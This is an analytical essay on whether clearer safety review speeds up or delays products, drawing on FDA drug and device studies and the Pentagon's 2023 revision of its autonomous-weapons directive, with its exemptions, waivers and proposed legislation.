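Pressure for speed can also push reviewers toward approval, because rejecting a product or asking for another trial makes them look slow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a 2026 White House memorandum that tells agencies to "responsibly accelerate" military AI and gives the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the weapons directive. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy".

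Wood and Hamilton propose saving time by placing legal and military advisers inside defense firms, where they could point out problems while a weapon is still in development. Companies could choose whether to take the advice, and the advisers would add no oversight. This could spare firms a lot of rework. But advisers who have spent two years helping a firm get its weapon through review may not be impartial about whether it should pass.

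Dependence on industry does not always bias reviewers toward approval. FDA officials also fear blame for approving a harmful drug, which pushes them toward refusal, as the delay to human insulin showed. A reviewer's bias depends on which mistake would harm the reviewer more. Governments can also change these incentives. In the Indian experiment, auditors reported more truthfully and plants cut their pollution under a new audit system that gave the auditors better incentives. Capture is therefore a reason to look at who appoints, pays and judges the reviewers, which a developer's guide to the procedure seldom covers.

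### When more deployments outweigh safer ones

Clear review can increase total harm even if its supporters are right that it makes each product safer and brings more products into use. If review removes a share *c* of the harm per deployment and multiplies the number of deployments by *m*, total harm is multiplied by *m*(1 − *c*). It falls only if this factor is less than 1.

If ten deployments each do 1 unit of harm, total harm is 10. If review then cuts the harm per deployment by 40%, to 0.6, and the number of deployments doubles to 20, total harm rises to 12. Review would have to cut harm per deployment by 50% to keep the total at 10. The required cut is 20% if deployments rise by a quarter and 90% if they rise tenfold.

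The result also depends on what the clear review replaces. If it replaces a vague review that few developers finished, *m* may be large. If it replaces no review at all, *m* may be below 1, and then any cut in harm per deployment reduces total harm. If it replaces a ban that worked, there was no harm before, so every harmful deployment adds to the total.

The formula treats *c* and *m* as independent, but they may not be. The projects that a clear procedure brings forward could be more or less dangerous than the earlier ones. Heavy use can also weaken the safeguards. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington about this problem. If an operator has to check twice as many targets in the same time, each check will probably be worse, and a safeguard that worked in trials will remove less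 harm in the field.

The formula also leaves out benefits, and counting only harm would rule out nearly every useful technology. If each deployment in the example does 1 unit of good, the total good rises from 10 to 20 while the harm rises from 10 to 12, for a net gain of 8 units. Each extra deployment needs to do only 0.2 units of good to offset the extra harm. A review that fails the break-even test can therefore still be worth having.

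A new product may also replace something harmful. Suppose each of the ten extra deployments replaces an older product that did 0.8 units of harm. Before the change, the ten new products and the ten old ones together did 18 units of harm. Afterward, the twenty new products do 12. This comparison works for a cancer drug that replaces a more toxic one, but not for a weapon so cheap and easy to use that armies make attacks they would not otherwise have made, because those attacks replace nothing.

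Khlaaf and Myers West argue that average human performance is the wrong safety standard for AI systems because they fail in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human mistakes. That is a good reason to examine AI failures separately, since one software fault could affect every copy of a weapon at once. But a military that forgoes an automated defense will still rely on people, whose mistakes also kill.

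### Who bears the harm, and who can stop it

Adding up benefits and harms makes most sense when they fall on the same people. A patient who takes a drug gets both its benefits and its side effects, and can weigh them with a doctor. Suppose that in the example above, users get all the benefits and bystanders suffer all the harm. When deployments double, users gain 10 units and bystanders lose 2. The total goes up, but the bystanders are worse off and had no say in the decision.

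Bystanders bear much of the risk of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its advocacy paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will hit. In the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bonnie Docherty, lead author of a report on these weapons, predicts that police forces and border guards will use them too. A missile defense that fires in time also protects civilians, but those civilians may live in a different country from the people a mistaken launch would kill.

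A review can also miss harm to bystanders because of how it defines failure. The 2012 directive counted unintended *damage* to people or objects as a failure, while the 2023 version counts the *use of force* against unintended people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that a weapon could now hit its intended target, wreck civilian infrastructure nearby and still not count as a failure. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. If Human Rights Watch is right, the number of failures counted in review could fall sharply while harm to civilians fell by less.

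AI models can also harm bystanders. A criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the patients would suffer whether or not they had ever used AI. They would depend on the safeguards that the developer chose or a reviewer required.

The case for quick approval also depends on whether anyone can recall a product that turns out to be dangerous. Suppose a product will stay in use for ten years unless it is recalled. If it is sound, it does 4 units of good a year, and if it is faulty, it does 6 units of harm a year. The two are equally likely, and one year of use will show which is true. If the maker can recall the product, approving it at once is worth 17 units on average, from an expected loss of 1 in the first year and an even chance of gaining 36 over the other nine. If nobody can recall it, approving it at once is worth −10, the average of a gain of 40 and a loss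 of 60.

If a year of testing before release would also reveal the fault, testing first is worth 18 units, because it gives an even chance of nine good years with no risk of a bad one. Compared with immediate approval, that is a gain of only 1 unit for the product that can be recalled, but 28 for the one that cannot.

A drug's maker can usually withdraw it after approval, and doctors can stop prescribing it, though neither step undoes any deaths it has already caused. Whether a weapon can be withdrawn depends on who holds it. The US military can ground its own weapons, but Human Rights Watch points out that it loses exclusive control of any it sends abroad. A company can largely withdraw an AI model that it keeps on its own servers, but a model is hard to withdraw once its weights are public. A reviewer could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before the company publishes the weights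 than before it sells access.

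## Does clear review bring products out sooner, or mostly delay them?

Some economists think that safety review mainly adds expense and delay, however clear it is. A drug company that knows exactly which trials the FDA wants still has to pay for them and wait for the results. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, studied new drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2018. Companies took about four years on average to go from starting phase 3 trials to submitting an application, while a standard FDA review takes ten months. Clear instructions about the application can shorten the review, but they shorten the trial period only if they change the trials.

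These economists and the supporters of clarity could both be right, because the economists usually compare review with no review, or strict review with lighter review.

### When the law demands more proof, or less

Congress tightened US drug law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Until then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA did not object within a set period. The 1962 amendments made the review stricter by also requiring proof that the drug worked. They also reversed the default, so the company could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it.

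In his 1973 study of the amendments, Sam Peltzman used the relationship between market size and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. He predicted about 40 a year, close to the average for the previous decade, but the actual number was about 16. He also concluded that the law had saved patients little money on useless drugs, because doctors had already been quick to stop prescribing drugs that did not work. He estimated that the amendments cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

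The main criticism is that Peltzman had no comparison group. He blamed the law for the whole gap between the predicted and actual number of new drugs, but that number had started falling before 1962, and it also fell in Europe, where the amendments did not apply. Companies may already have found the easier drugs, and thalidomide could have made them more cautious regardless of the law.

Rogers had a better comparison, because the FDA changed the rules for some types of medical device and left others alone. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device generally needs full approval based on clinical evidence, which costs the maker $75 million on average. A Class II device usually gets a lighter review, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For most Class I devices, the maker only has to register its facility.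 Moving a device type from Class III to Class II therefore replaces a strict review with a light one, and moving a type from Class II to Class I removes the review.

Rogers compared each device type that the FDA moved with types that it did not move at the time. He used three sets of comparison types: those with similar past numbers of patents and new firms, those with similar medical uses, and those that the FDA moved only years later. Patenting had followed similar trends in the moved and unmoved types for ten years before the change.

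The FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. Before the change, makers of each type submitted about one new device and filed about eight patents a year. Afterward, both numbers were roughly 2.4 to 4.4 times as high, depending on the comparison group. Firms that had never submitted a device to the FDA entered each type about once a decade before the change and about seven times a decade after it. Patents rose gradually, as one would expect if firms were starting new research, but submissions jumped at once. Rogers suggests that some firms had finished products they had held back because approval was costly, and that others already had approval to sell theirs in Europe. If so, the strict review had been delaying products that were ready for use.

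Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new firms rose by 72%, and prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Patents also increased, but not significantly against Rogers's preferred comparison group. The rise in new firms suggests that buyers did not shun the devices for lack of review, a risk raised by the argument about demand. But these were familiar products such as ventilator tubing, which hospitals had used for years and could judge for themselves.

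Rogers measured safety by counting reports of deaths, hospitalizations and life-threatening events. These reports rose after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but the rise could have been due to chance. With only 12 device types, a real increase would have been hard to detect. In a summary of an earlier version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers wrote that some adverse event rates had gone up. The fall in serious events came after moves from Class II to Class I, and Rogers attributes it to lost legal protection and mature products. The FDA had chosen these types partly for their low rates of adverse events, so the result may not hold for a new kind of implant.

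A move to Class II may also make the requirements clearer, since the maker can compare its product with an existing device. Small firms and firms with little FDA experience increased their innovation most, possibly because the lighter review was cheaper or because it took less know-how to get through.

### What published guidance changes

The economist Ariel Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, looked at how long the FDA took to approve 693 drugs and 847 high-risk devices submitted between 1977 and 2007. The first drug for a disease took 19.3 months on average, compared with 23.5 for all drugs, but the first device of its kind took 21.5 months, compared with 18.1 for all devices. After adjusting for other differences, Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in approval than the next one. The published article, *Innovation under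 Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of that delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Drug applications and trials follow a standard pattern, but devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the law accepts several kinds of evidence for them, including trials without matched controls. A device maker can therefore misjudge what evidence the FDA will want. Stern retells the case of Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts and believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

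The first device of a new kind might take longer to approve because reviewers do not understand the technology, or because nobody has settled how to judge it. These problems usually occur together, so Stern looked for products that had only one of them. The FDA gives each kind of device a product code. It approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some newer defibrillators their own codes because their designs had changed, for instance by using two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Reviewers knew the technology well by then, yet the first defibrillator in each new code still took longer to approve. Once Stern accounted for whether a code was new, whether the technology was new did not help explain approval times.

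Stern then looked at nine device types for which the FDA had published guidance on how it would evaluate them. The FDA received the first application for a drug-coated stent, a tube that holds an artery open, in 2002 but did not publish guidance on these stents until 2008, after five applications and four approvals. Across the nine types, devices won approval about 40%, or 6.1 months, faster after the guidance than before it. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, the saving was 6.6 months for drug-coated stents but 2.8 months for heart valves.

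Guidance can save time for both the FDA and the maker, who typically go through at least two rounds of questions and answers before a decision. If the maker knows the questions in advance, it can answer them in the application, and reviewers don't have to invent criteria as they go.

Some of the time saved may have come from experience, because the FDA publishes guidance after it has handled several similar devices. The defibrillators suggest that experience is not enough, since reviewers who had known the technology for more than a decade were still slow when the code was new. The guidance may also have changed how much proof the FDA wanted. If the FDA used it to ask makers for a longer trial before applying, the review could get shorter while the device reached patients later. Stern measured only the time from application to approval, only for approved devices, and did not assess whether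 faster approval made patients less safe.

Guidance comes too late to help the first firm with a new kind of product, because the FDA works out what to ask partly by reviewing early products. Pioneers therefore bear the expense of developing a standard that their rivals then use. Firms that are short of money seem to avoid that role. Stern found that, among makers of heart and circulation devices, such firms made up a 25 to 52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers. According to FDAnews, she recommends that the FDA publish guidance faster and meet with developers earlier.

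### Early advice from the reviewer

Congress created the Breakthrough Therapy Designation in 2012 for drugs that treat serious conditions and look substantially better than existing treatments in early trials. The FDA gives their developers intensive advice, with senior managers involved, on questions such as which patients to enroll and what to measure. The drugs must still meet the same legal standard for approval as any other drug.

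The designated drugs differed from the rest. More of them treated cancer, for example, and they had higher rates of adverse events. Chandra and colleagues therefore compared them with drugs from before 2012 that would probably have earned the designation if it had existed. They matched drugs on features such as disease area, boxed warnings and use of other fast-track programs, and found 23 earlier drugs to compare with the 60 designated ones. They also matched 167 drugs without the designation to 109 earlier drugs, to see how development times were changing regardless of the designation.

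To illustrate this comparison with invented numbers, suppose late-stage trials of ordinary drugs took 40 months before 2012 and 44 months afterward, a 10% increase. Trials of drugs with a breakthrough-type designation went from 40 months to 34 over the same period. Without the designation, these trials would probably also have taken 44 months, so it shortened them by 10 months out of 44, or about 23%.

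The real estimate was also a 23% reduction in the time from the start of phase 3 trials to the application. A different calculation gave a reduction of 356 days. The FDA's review time did not change. Chandra and colleagues still reported 23% when they published the study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2026. In a follow-up, Stern (2024) used comparison drugs that FDA experts had picked and found a 30% reduction in the time from the meeting that ends phase 2 to approval.

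To assess safety, Chandra and colleagues counted the adverse events that patients, doctors and companies reported to the FDA in a drug's first two to six months on the market. The total rose for designated drugs, but the rate per patient did not detectably rise, and the researchers could rule out a rise in that rate of more than 20%. They kept the period short because the FDA often approves a drug for further diseases after about six months, which makes it hard to tell which use caused the harm. The short period means they would have missed any harm that took a year to appear.

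The designation may have saved time by allowing simpler trials. Phase 3 trials of designated drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to be randomized (chance decides which patients get the new drug) and 45 points less likely to be double-blind (neither patients nor doctors know who got it). Randomization and blinding make it harder to mistake luck or hope for a real effect. Offord's *Questions Raised About “Breakthrough” Therapies’ Clinical Support* describes a study in the medical journal JAMA that also found that breakthrough drugs won approval on weaker trial evidence.

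Chandra and colleagues, one of whom works at the FDA, reply that simpler trials can be the right choice for some diseases. If a tumor that would otherwise have grown shrinks after treatment, the drug is the likely cause, even without a control group. Patients may also be more willing to join a trial in which everyone gets the new drug, and about 40% of cancer trials recruit fewer people than planned. The FDA may have advised developers that a simple trial would satisfy its existing policy, which would make review clearer. It may also have accepted less evidence for drugs it had already labeled breakthroughs, which would make review less strict in practice.

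Breakthrough drugs might also have moved faster even without advice. The FDA chooses them for their strong early results, and a shorter trial can be enough to show that a drug works when its effect is large. The researchers matched drugs on signs of importance, such as FDA priority status, but not on the size of the early effect.

They did check drugs in Fast Track, an older program with nearly the same benefits except for the intensive advice and the commitment from senior managers. Development of those drugs did not speed up after 2012. This makes it more likely that the advice or the senior managers' attention caused the time saving, though the comparison cannot separate their effects.

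### Promised rules and flexible reviewers

An official statement meant to clarify the rules can leave developers less certain. In July 2007 an FDA task force reported on nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles, for instance to carry a drug to its target. The task force concluded that the agency's existing powers were adequate, but warned that the particles "may change the regulatory status/regulatory pathway" of a product. The FDA promised more detailed guidance, but the first draft did not come out until June 2011.

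Kwon, Youtie and colleagues, in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, examined whether companies kept turning nanomedicine research into products during the wait. They counted how often US patents cited 41,321 papers on drug delivery with tiny particles, and compared them with 2,705 papers on synthetic biology, where the FDA had made no such announcement. Nanomedicine papers published after the 2007 report received fewer patent citations relative to the synthetic biology papers. The drop was larger for papers on emerging topics, where developers had the least precedent.

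This fits Stokey's model, in which firms wait once they know a rule is coming. Patent citations are an indirect measure, though, and the gap could also have opened because synthetic biology was becoming more attractive to inventors. Kwon and colleagues looked for supporting evidence in FDA applications from the year before and the year after the draft guidance, and concluded that uncertainty had probably suppressed business activity. If they are right, the FDA might have done less harm by saying nothing until the guidance was ready.

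Researchers writing in The Conversation studied US approvals of hydroelectric plants proposed by entrepreneurs from 1978 to 2014. Entrepreneurs received a license 22.5% sooner on average where state regulators had more discretion, which raises a different problem for supporters of clear procedures. The researchers measured discretion by counting the laws that limited how agencies could interpret and carry out policy. They argue that established power companies lobby legislators for rules that keep newcomers out, and that regulators with more freedom can resist this pressure.

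A regulator can have wide discretion and still tell applicants exactly what it wants. The laws in the study limited the agency's discretion, and they may have lengthened the process without giving developers useful guidance. States with fewer such laws may also have differed in other ways that made licensing faster. The Conversation's summary gives no figures for damage to rivers or fish, so it doesn't show whether faster licensing harmed them.

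Discretion makes a review harder to predict when officials change or disagree. The Breakthrough program also relies on it, since senior officials advise each developer about its own drug. That advice can fit an unusual product better than a general guidance document can, but it takes up senior officials' time, while a hundred firms can read a published document without taking up more staff time. Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the program, so the agency had to take staff time from other work.

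### Clarity, lighter demands or more attention?

To isolate the effect of clarity, a study would need a case where developers learned more about what a review requires while the amount of proof demanded and the reviewer's effort stayed the same. Peltzman and Rogers mainly measured the effect of how much proof was demanded. Their results support the view that demanding evidence holds some products back, and stating the same demands more clearly might have held back many of the same products.

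Stern's study of guidance comes closest to isolating the effect of clarity, because publishing criteria does not by itself lower the legal standard or give an applicant more of the reviewer's time. It supports the claim that a review with published criteria gets a device approved faster than the same review without them. It doesn't show that a clear review is faster than no review.

The Breakthrough program combined better information with senior attention and simpler trials, but comparing experienced and inexperienced firms gives a hint about the effect of information alone. Experienced firms should already have known much of what the FDA wanted, so if better information was what saved time, inexperienced firms should have gained more. Chandra and colleagues found that they did when time was measured from the start of phase 3, but that both groups gained about the same when it was measured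 from the start of phase 2.

The effect of clarity is even harder to isolate in the evidence on safety. Rogers studied devices with less review or none, and the Breakthrough result may depend partly on how the FDA chose the drugs. An agency could run a better test by drafting guidance for 20 device types and publishing ten of the documents, chosen by lottery, a year before the rest. The required evidence and the number of reviewers would have to stay the same. Researchers could then measure the time from first trial to first sale, including products that makers abandoned, and track injuries per patient for several years.

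## Autonomous weapons: what a clearer Pentagon review changed

The Pentagon's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 is fairly close to a test of clearer procedures, because it kept the two rounds of approval from the 2012 version and gave developers better instructions for getting through them. But it also changed which weapons need approval, and Pentagon officials have said little in public about the results.

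### Legal review

Lawyers review a new American weapon before the military buys it, whether or not it is autonomous. Many other countries do this because of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a country that has joined the treaty studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The treaty creates no outside body to check these conclusions, and countries don't have to publish them.

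The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it by treaty. The Pentagon has reviewed weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. The current directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), repeats this review requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

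Lawyers reviewing a weapon check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether anyone can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. A rifle passes easily, even though a soldier could use it to commit a crime. An autonomous weapon is harder to judge, because its legality can depend on how well the software works in a particular place. Software that reliably tells tanks from buses in a desert may do much worse in a city. The lawyers therefore need the engineers' test results, but the law of war sets no maximum error rate to compare them with.

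### Which weapons the senior review covers

The senior review is in addition to the legal review and ordinary testing. It applies to autonomous weapons but not to semi-autonomous ones, where an operator chooses the targets and the weapon may carry out the rest of the attack. The operator can choose a single target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to qualify. A missile fired at a tank column that the operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

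Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous if the military's tactics maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the chosen targets. So the same missile could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how commanders plan to use it.

The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes cyber weapons. Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

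### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs three approvals again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The 2012 version required approval from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs instead of the vice chairman.

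The officials mostly check designs and plans in the first round, and what the developer has built and tested in the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and tactics allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attack within the intended limits, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate check |
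| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can quickly correct its behavior |
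| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles | Use of the AI will follow the principles |
| Law | Preliminary legal review is complete | Legal review is complete |

A program manager can learn from this list what evidence to collect, but not how much is enough. Reviewers must decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate" and whether the tests are rigorous enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level differs between weapons and situations. This is reasonable because a missile interceptor has seconds to act, while a weapon that hunts tanks may have an hour. But two reviewers could disagree about the same test results.

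The directive also leaves the definition of failure to judgment. Developers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself sets no numerical threshold.

The revision also gives the reviewers no deadline. A weapon that needs senior review waits until all three officials approve it. The revision therefore made the process clearer but did not make its length or outcome much more predictable, so a defense firm short of cash would still not know how long its money had to last.

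### Exemptions and waivers

The 2023 version lists four kinds of weapon that do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, with an operator supervising;
- autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also with an operator supervising;
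- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. Supervision means that an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but does not have to approve each shot. Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming than a person can track.

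Exempt weapons skip only the review by the three senior officials. They must still undergo the directive's testing, which includes trials against an enemy who adapts. The military must also record why it considers a weapon exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding, which the 2012 version did not require.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 wording seems to require the three reviewers to request a waiver together, whereas now any one of four officials can request it. The 2012 DoD text also excluded legal review from the waiver, and the new version has no such exception. A separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to have lawyers review every autonomous weapon. So lawyers should still do their review under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to confirm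 it. Neither version limits how long a waiver can last.

### Why no weapon had needed review by 2019

Some outsiders read the 2012 directive as a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon also believed it banned them. He remembers the opposite mistake among advocacy groups, which seemed to think the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement".

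In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required senior review. Supporters of clearer procedures could take this as a sign that confusion had stopped projects before they reached the reviewers.

There are several other explanations. The technology may not have been ready. Breaking Defense reported in early 2023 that the most advanced programs were still experimental, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed jets, and the Navy's uncrewed Sea Hunter ship. The review starts only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets, either because commanders preferred it or to avoid the review. And some programs may have received waivers, a possibility Breaking Defense also raised.

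A clearer text would help with misunderstanding and confusion about how to apply, but not with immature software or a general's reluctance to use it. The spokesperson's statement doesn't show which of these obstacles mattered most, so it is weak evidence that vagueness had held weapons back.

The lack of cases may also have made the new instructions harder to write. The FDA usually reviews several devices of a new kind before it publishes guidance on them, but the Pentagon may have had to tell developers how to pass review without having seen anyone do so.

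According to Human Rights Watch, an unnamed Pentagon official told advocacy groups in January 2023 that the department was "constantly having conversations" about whether particular weapons needed review. This suggests that some program managers knew about the rule by then and were asking how it applied to them.

### Clearer instructions and wider exemptions

The 2023 revision named the director of the emerging capabilities policy office as the person to whom program managers send requests. It added a full-page flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. It also set up a working group that advises programs on whether they need review and helps them find problems before the senior review. Its members come from the offices that have a say in the decision, including the Pentagon's lawyers and testers.

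Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the group's value would depend largely on who its members were. He thought the idea useful because the questions are technical and differ so much between, say, a submarine-hunting drone and an armed robot dog. Horowitz described the changes at the time as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said bureaucratic deadlines had set the timing, because the department must update, reissue or cancel its directives every ten years.

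The exemptions also changed. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed bases, or that defended crewed vehicles from on board. The new version extends this exemption to networked defenses, where the weapon is in a different place from the base it protects, and adds an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

Comparing individual weapons under the two versions helps to separate the effects of clarity and exemption. The weapons in this table are simplified examples.

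| Weapon | 2012 version | 2023 version | What could bring it into use sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts enemy tanks | Senior review | Senior review | Clearer instructions |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from drones | Senior review | Exempt | The new exemption |
| Supervised interceptor that protects a distant base over a network | Not clearly exempt | Exempt | The wider exemption |
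| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | Exempt | Exempt | Correcting the belief in a ban |
| Approved weapon with substantially different targeting software | No explicit rule | New senior review | Neither change, since the rule adds a review |

Only the tank-hunting drone gives a fair test of whether a clearer senior review is faster than a vaguer one. The ship gun that became exempt might reach the fleet sooner, but only because it no longer needs the senior review. That would support critics of regulation, who think less review means more products, at least as much as it would support advocates of clarity.

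The two effects could easily be confused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the military fielded two autonomous weapons in the four years before the revision and ten in the four years after. Six of the ten defend uncrewed vehicles and would have needed review under the old rules, so the exemption might account for all six. That leaves four weapons to compare with the earlier two, and better software or the war in Ukraine could explain the difference. A real count would need the same breakdown.

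Kallenborn argues that the new exemption makes autonomous weapons much easier to use in general, because "defending" can cover so much. If a drone is flying over enemy territory, almost any weapon it carries could be described as defending it. A robot dog carrying supplies and an autonomous cannon for self-defense could wander near enemy tanks and fight them without senior approval, provided it did not target people, though Kallenborn's interviewer pointed out that tanks usually have people inside.

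On that reading, the revision made the review procedure clearer but left it unclear which weapons need review. A developer has a reason to describe an attack drone as one that defends itself. The working group can reject that description, but only if the developer asks for advice. The requirement to document exemptions helps a little because it leaves a record that an inspector could check later.

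The network exemption has its own safety problem. Breaking Defense notes that if an enemy jams the network, a remote operator may be unable to see what the weapon is doing, and the weapon could still fire. Firing could save a base from a missile attack or cause an accident. The directive requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon, even when it fails. A developer would have to explain how an operator could do that without a connection, but the three senior officials would not review that explanation for an exempt weapon.

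Another deletion is less worrying than it looks. The 2012 exemption covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles only if they could not start choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version omits this condition, but exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone that chose its own targets whenever the enemy jammed it would have such a mode, and would need review unless another exemption covered it.

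### The myths after 2023

In 2025 Horowitz complained that three myths were still holding back autonomous weapons. Some people believed that the weapons were banned, that a human had to be in the loop, or that the directive restricted research, prototypes and experiments, which it doesn't regulate. The third myth could do the most damage to a new program, because a manager who believed it might never build the prototype that would show whether the idea worked.

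Horowitz describes weapons that he thinks current policy could allow. In one example, a commander authorizes an attack and a pilot launches a missile where communications are jammed. The missile searches for an enemy aircraft and destroys it, and nobody can call it back after launch. He thinks the commander's and pilot's decisions supply the human judgment that the directive requires. He expects an autonomous tank to be much harder to approve, because it would meet so many situations and targets on the ground.

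A developer can probably learn more about the likely outcome of a review from these examples than from the directive's wording. But they come from a former official writing in his own name, and the officials who now approve weapons don't have to agree with him.

Even careful readers can get the directive wrong. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer describes senior review as required for "covered" semi-autonomous weapons, though the 2023 directive requires it only for weapons that can operate autonomously. Program managers who have never read the directive are likely to make bigger mistakes.

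If many officials never learned what the 2023 revision said, as Horowitz complains, it is a poor test of the effect of clarity. The revision could have little effect on fielding even if clarity matters a great deal to those who understand the text. But his evidence that the myths did harm is weak. He names no program that stopped because of one, and he is defending a policy that his own office wrote. Still, it would take little effort for the department to try explaining the policy better, as he wants, whether or not he is right about how much harm the myths have done.

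### What Congress can find out

The public record is too thin to show whether the revision sped up fielding. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. No approval has been announced, but reviewers could have approved or refused several weapons in secret.

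Congress has required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees more about autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 defense act requires the secretary of defense to report any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the review.

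These reports could let the committees see whether weapons are being approved. To judge whether clarity is the reason, they would also need to know when programs applied, how many gave up and how many the reviewers rejected. Three approvals in a year would be a success for a clear process if three programs had applied and each waited four months, but not if twelve had applied and nine were still waiting after two years.

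The committees could also ask for the records of exempt weapons. These would show how many developers called their weapons defensive, and whether the working group agreed. The 2012 version did not require anyone to document an exemption, so earlier records are probably less complete. Even the Pentagon may find it hard to compare the years before and after the revision.

The same secrecy makes it hard to judge whether senior review prevents accidents. An approval shows that three officials thought a weapon was safe enough, but not how often it later attacked the wrong target. Measuring the review's effect would require comparing failures among weapons that passed it with failures among similar weapons that were exempt or received a waiver. Neither the advocacy groups that predict more harm nor the weapons' supporters can make that comparison from public information.

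### The Coons-Reed bill

The senior review exists only as Pentagon policy, so a new administration can rewrite it. Horowitz noted in 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive, and in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update it. Developers who expect new rules have a reason to wait for them, even if the current ones are clear.

Writing the review into law would make it more stable, and in June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed doing so. Their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". This policy combines the two aims of the argument for clear review, more deployment and more safety.

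Some of the bill's changes would probably speed up approval. A developer would no longer need three officials to agree. Only the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify a weapon, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to stop a weapon. The remaining decision-maker, who is responsible for advancing military technology, may understand the weapon best but also has a reason to want it to succeed.

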